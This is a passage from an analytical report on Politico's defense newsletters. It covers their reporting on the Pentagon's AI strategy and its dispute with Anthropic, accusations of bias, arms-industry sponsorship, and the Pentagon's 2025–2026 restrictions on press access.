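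Albergotti had predicted that the Pentagon would use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic comply, but Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation instead. By October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

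### The AI strategy and autonomous weapons

The trade press covered the January 2026 strategy closely. DefenseScoop previewed it in December, more than a month before its release. Vincent (2025), in *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale*, reported from Michael's account that the Pentagon would give commercial AI tools directly to users, in three categories based on what they needed them for. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) described the six-page document and its seven "pace-setting projects," and noted that it was the Pentagon's third such strategy in four years. Defense One's Patrick Tucker also pointed out how much it resembled the Biden administration's 2023 version, which had also called for quick adoption.

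No outside source credits Politico with a story on the strategy itself, though Politico very likely covered it, since Hegseth announced it publicly. The closest match is the Eoyang interview, which Albergotti listed next to Tucker's article as further reading.

Nobody outside Politico appears to have credited it or either newsletter with a story mainly about autonomous weapons. The weapons come up in the Anthropic dispute, as one of the company's two forbidden uses, and in Eoyang's remark about killer robots.

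In 2026, senators questioned whether the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons was keeping up with its plans, a subject that would have suited Morning Defense because it involved both policy and a budget request. The Pentagon wanted to increase funding for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones and other uncrewed systems, from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year, a more than 240-fold increase. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes a complaint in the Senate that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that the policy, Directive 3000.09, was never designed for. Marine Corps Times quoted one of the senators as saying that the department's policies "lag behind."

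It's unclear whether Morning Defense covered the senators' questions, though subscribers may well have read about them there.

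## Where the reporting comes from and which way it leans

People who call Politico slanted may mean that it favors a party, that its reporters are too close to the people they cover, or that its owner and sponsors influence what it prints. Nearly all the accusations of party bias are about Politico as a whole, while the best-documented complaints about sponsors are specifically about the defense newsletters.

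### Party bias

The loudest accusations of bias have come from the right. In February 2025 President Trump called the government's Politico subscriptions a payoff for stories flattering to Democrats. The spending records don't support that claim. A month later Martín Varsavsky, an entrepreneur on the board of Politico's parent company, Axel Springer, wrote on X that a Politico article about Israeli strikes on Gaza was "one-sided Hamas support." He also called Politico's reporters "woke" and complained that their bosses didn't dare fire them.

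The article was an Associated Press story that Politico had republished in full, a common practice. *Pressure at POLITICO* (Darcy, 2025) reported that Varsavsky admitted he hadn't realized this. He left the board on March 26, saying that Politico's coverage didn't meet his ethical standards but that Axel Springer's German papers, Bild and Die Welt, were balanced and fair. A company spokesman said Axel Springer and Varsavsky had already agreed on his departure as part of a reorganization (Brussels Signal, 2025). The resignation is therefore weak evidence of bias. Varsavsky also had strong political views, and had helped get an article by Elon Musk endorsing the far-right Alternative for Germany into Die Welt.

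Liberals have complained too. In 2022 a profile of Mathias Döpfner, Axel Springer's chief executive, revealed that he had written a private email favorable to Trump. Many on the left concluded that the email compromised his plan for a nonpartisan Politico, according to AllSides' *Politico’s New Owner Under Fire for Email Complimenting Trump Administration*.

AllSides, best known for rating news outlets, has rated Politico "Lean Left" for several years, one step from the center on a five-step scale. It uses reviews by its own panel and surveys in which people of different politics judge articles with the branding removed. Media Bias/Fact Check, a smaller site that relies on its staff's reading, calls Politico "left-center." These ratings describe the average tone of a whole site, and AllSides doesn't rate accuracy. The raters probably see little of Morning Defense because it is behind a paywall.

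Some of Politico's decisions don't fit a simple left-wing lean. In 2024 it received documents leaked from Trump's campaign, confirmed that they were genuine and declined to report their contents, although in 2016 it had written extensively about emails stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. In January 2021 it let the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro write an edition of Playbook defending House Republicans who opposed Trump's second impeachment. More than 100 employees signed a letter protesting the decision, and the editor refused to apologize. The staff may well be to the left of Politico's management.

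None of this is about the military. On military AI, the expert Politico quoted criticizing Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic had helped write Trump's AI plans, and a partisan newsletter would be unlikely to seek out a critic with that background.

### Closeness to insiders

Access reporting is journalism that depends on continuing contact with the officials and insiders it covers. A reporter talks to the same aides, officers and lobbyists every week until one shares a draft bill or a nominee's name. The reporter publishes first, the source gets their version of events published, and both have a reason to talk again.

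*Punchbowl and power in Washington, DC* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2022) describes this happening at Punchbowl News, whose founders used to write Politico's Playbook. In the fall of 2021, one of them, Jake Sherman, stood outside a closed meeting of House Democrats while someone inside texted him. He posted that Nancy Pelosi, then the Speaker, was asking supporters of an infrastructure bill to stand up. According to the article, people in Washington call such an item a "scooplet." A lobbyist told the magazine that Punchbowl helped her judge whether a bill was going to move. Jonathan Salant, one of the last local-newspaper correspondents in the capital, saw "a lot fewer questions about policy" and more interest in who attacked whom first.

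Morning Defense has similar customers, so it probably faces the same pressure. A contractor's lobbyist can act the same day on news that a subcommittee will cut a program or that an official is leaving. It takes much longer to find out whether a targeting system mistakes buses for trucks, or to decide whether anyone should field it, and the answers seldom affect that week's vote. This favors stories about personnel, budgets and legislative tactics over technical or ethical assessment. Nobody seems to have counted the newsletters' items by subject, though, so this is a criticism of the genre more than a finding about Politico.

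In CJR's *The Pentagon Press Corps Is Gone* (2025), James Risen, a Pulitzer-winning national security reporter, said that Pentagon reporters get so close to certain generals or units that they "begin to kind of carry water for them." He thought reporters who cover the CIA had become more adversarial because the agency gives them no press passes. A reporter for an independent military outlet replied anonymously that worry about upsetting a source had never changed a story. That may be true, but access can also affect which stories a reporter thinks of writing.

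The better defense of relying on insiders is that much of the news has no other source. Outsiders learn about budget drafts, contract talks and disputes between the services only when someone inside describes them. CJR's *The Press Leaves the Pentagon* (2025) argues that some of the most consequential reporting on America's wars came from the field. That is a good argument for covering the effects of drone strikes from the field, but reporters there won't learn why the Pentagon bought the drones.

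Reporters on this beat also have contact with the companies they cover. Joe Gould, for example, is listed as a speaker at Govini's 2026 summit, though that isn't evidence of bias towards the industry.

### Axel Springer's principles

Axel Springer's corporate principles, which it calls "the essentials," include support for democracy and free speech, a united Europe, the alliance between Europe and the United States, Israel's right to exist, and a free-market economy. NatSec Daily regularly covers the transatlantic alliance, and Morning Defense covers an industry of private companies with one main customer, so the principles directly concern subjects that both newsletters cover.

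When Axel Springer bought Politico in 2021, Döpfner said that staff would have to adhere to the principles. The company then announced that, unlike journalists at Bild, they wouldn't have to sign a pledge. On a call in April 2026, Döpfner told Politico's staff that "Nobody has to sign the essentials," but advised anyone who disagreed with one to work elsewhere, according to a recording described in Jewish Insider's *Politico’s owner, Axel Springer, doubles down on corporate principles* (2026). So the principles don't bind Politico's journalists by contract, but they could still slowly shape the newsroom by affecting who applies and who leaves.

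Semafor reported that Döpfner was answering a letter from employees who thought his opinion articles for Politico risked "the appearance of editorial slant." One article urged Europe to support the United States and Israel in their war with Iran. The employees wanted a disclaimer on such pieces and rigorous fact-checking, and they wanted artwork promoting the principles removed from Politico's Virginia offices. On the call, a reporter said editors would ask for evidence if a news story called Iran an aggressor seeking nuclear weapons, as Döpfner had. Döpfner thought the point too obvious to need proof and promised to write more such articles.

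Jonathan Greenberger, who was about to become editor-in-chief, said of Döpfner, "He's not going to tell me what to do." He added that the principles allowed, and even required, critical coverage of Israel, NATO and free trade. Politico's output that spring gives him some support. An owner enforcing the principles would presumably have stopped its sympathetic profile of Francesca Albanese, a United Nations official and fierce critic of Israel. Politico also published a cartoon about the Iran war that critics called antisemitic, but withdrew it, saying it fell short of its standards. The principles are not known to have changed a story in either defense newsletter.

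### Weapons makers and AI companies as sponsors

Arms companies have sponsored the newsletters. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Politico quietly scrubs Lockheed Martin from national security newsletter* (2021), Lockheed Martin, the largest American weapons manufacturer, was the sponsor from late March 2021, and Northrop Grumman was the sponsor before that. The May 10 edition of Morning Defense had "Presented by Lockheed Martin" under the headline and an advertisement for the F-35 fighter further down. Responsible Statecraft describes NatSec Daily as the new name of Morning Defense but also mentions a paid Morning Defense in September 2021. Most likely the free edition became NatSec Daily and kept the sponsor, while the paid edition kept the old name.

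On August 16, as the United States was withdrawing from Afghanistan, a tweet about the sponsorship went viral. Lockheed's name disappeared from that afternoon's edition and, by evening, from the archive, with no editor's note. The site said this might have been a technical error. Politico and Lockheed didn't respond to its questions. The advertisements returned after about a month.

Politico published reporter Lee Hudson's cheerful account of a visit to Skunk Works, Lockheed's secretive research site in California, which Hudson compared to Willy Wonka's chocolate factory. Responsible Statecraft's *Politico runs Lockheed Martin puff piece amid sponsorship questions* (2021) asked whether Lockheed had paid for the article. Hudson had told readers that the company was seeking support for more Pentagon business, which advertisements don't usually say so openly. On September 3, Morning Defense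 ran an item about the jobs that Lockheed's F-16 work would bring to Johnstown, Pennsylvania.

These two items are the closest thing to evidence that sponsorship altered the coverage, but they don't prove it. A newsletter for lobbyists and congressional staff would probably have run the jobs item anyway, and an invitation to a secret factory would tempt any defense reporter. The Quincy Institute, which publishes Responsible Statecraft, is a think tank critical of the arms industry and had reason to interpret the coverage unfavorably. Responsible Statecraft's *Lockheed Martin ads resurface on Politico foreign policy newsletter* (2021) quotes Politico's reply that its sales team "has no influence whatsoever on editorial content" and doesn't tell reporters who the clients are. The second claim is odd, since the sponsor's name was at the top of the newsletter. Mandy Smithberger of the Project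 on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw the appearance of a conflict of interest. She was more worried about paid articles that look like news, because readers can at least recognize an ordinary advertisement.

Lockheed, Raytheon and a smaller firm, Improbable, sponsored Politico's Defense Summit in November 2022, and each got an "executive conversation" on stage. Politico's business executives asked the questions. Its chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, interviewed Lockheed's chief executive, and another Politico executive, Cally Baute, praised Raytheon's hypersonic weapons as "game changers for the military." The only challenge came from a protester with a sign reading "Lockheed Loves War," according to Responsible Statecraft's *Defense industry CEOs face tough questions at Politico conference ... from a protester* (2022). Using business staff kept the reporters out of it, but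 the audience could easily have mistaken the sessions for journalism.

Politico sells sponsorships of its other policy newsletters in the same way. Chevron has sponsored Morning Energy and a drug-industry lobby has sponsored the health newsletters, according to Heartland Daily News' *Legacy Media's Most Influential Newsletters Are Funded By Some Of America's Biggest Corporations*, a reprint from the conservative Daily Caller.

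AI companies have sponsored Politico's political newsletters. According to The American Mind's *How the Beltway Media Machine Works*, Anthropic sponsored Playbook in March 2026, right after its talks with the Pentagon broke down, and its advertisements were mostly about children and learning. The New World's *Under-fire Palantir goes on a pricey PR push* reported that Palantir paid more than £50,000 that spring to sponsor London Playbook. Palantir's advertisements promoted its work for Britain's health service. No independent account names an AI company as a sponsor of NatSec Daily or Morning Defense.

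The American Mind, a conservative journal, also quotes a former reporter at one of Washington's insider outlets on why the money matters. The reporter said Politico's newsroom is only about half of the company, and that so much financial dependence creates "an institutional alignment with corporate interests" even where no story is openly biased. That claim is hard to test, but it fits the evidence better than the idea that Lockheed buys articles. Companies that sponsor the newsletters also subscribe to Pro and talk to its reporters, so they would feature prominently in the coverage even without an improper deal.

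### Reporting without the run of the Pentagon

For decades, accredited reporters could walk the Pentagon's unclassified corridors and drop in on press officers. Politico was among the first outlets to lose office space there under Hegseth. On January 31, 2025, the Pentagon announced a "rotation" that gave space held by Politico, The New York Times and other major outlets mainly to conservative ones, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Pete Hegseth restricts journalists’ access inside Pentagon* (2025). In May, Hegseth required reporters to have escorts in more of the building, including around his own offices.

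The bigger break came that fall, beginning with a September memo that required reporters to pledge to get approval before releasing even unclassified information. After protests, the Pentagon made its own personnel responsible for getting approval, but reporters who solicited unauthorized information could still be deemed security risks and lose their badges. A public call for tips could count as solicitation, according to Axios' *What the new Pentagon media rules actually say*. The Pentagon argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect asking officials to break the law, and that reporters only had to acknowledge the policy, not agree with it. Tom Bowman, NPR's Pentagon correspondent, wrote that of course he had solicited information: "It's called journalism" (quoted in Bertuca, 2025, *Wave of news outlets reject Pentagon's new press access policy*).

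Reuters' *News outlets reject Pentagon press access policy* (2025) lists Politico among at least 30 organizations that refused to sign the policy, along with Fox News, Axios and the trade site Breaking Defense. Dozens of reporters handed in their badges on October 15. A week later, the Pentagon said that more than 60 journalists had accepted the rules, including 26 from the old press corps (The Washington Times, 2025).

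The New York Times sued in December. On March 20, 2026, Judge Paul Friedman ruled that parts of the policy violated the First and Fifth Amendments, and ordered the Pentagon to return the badges of seven Times journalists. Three days later, the Pentagon closed the Correspondents' Corridor, where reporters had their desks, promised an annex outside the building, and required an escort for every journalist, according to Axios' *Press groups denounce Pentagon's new media rules*. Friedman ruled on April 9 that these changes defied his order, but an appeals court temporarily let the escort rule stand.

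In June the Pentagon declared its press office a classified space and closed it to reporters except by appointment, saying that speechwriters who handle secret material had moved in (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Pentagon bars reporters from its press office*). Around the start of July a judge ordered the Pentagon to stop requiring escorts for New York Times journalists (ABC News, *Judge orders Pentagon to lift policy that NYT journalists be accompanied by an escort*, 2026). On July 16 an appeals court voted 2–1 to keep the requirement in place (CBS News, *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters*, 2026). That decision is provisional, and the court has agreed to hear the full appeal quickly (Singh, *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists*, 2026). It is unclear whether Politico's reporters, who weren't part of the case, have badges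 again.

A reporter with an escort can still attend a briefing or an arranged interview, but can no longer meet officials by chance. Barbara Starr, formerly of CNN, described running into the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on the way to lunch and asking for help with a story. Officials are also more afraid to talk. Thomas Brennan, who founded the military news site The War Horse, told CJR that he had never seen such resistance in 13 years.

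Morning Defense may have lost less than a newsletter that relied entirely on the Pentagon, because its writers have long covered Congress too. They can still reach committee aides, contractors, lobbyists and former officials without a Pentagon badge. If these sources now supply more of the news, the coverage will probably tilt further toward budgets, legislation and companies with products to sell. Risen hopes instead that reporters shut out of the Pentagon will become tougher. Some officials do still talk to reporters. In February 2026, four months after the walkout, one confirmed to Politico that Hegseth had given Anthropic an ultimatum.
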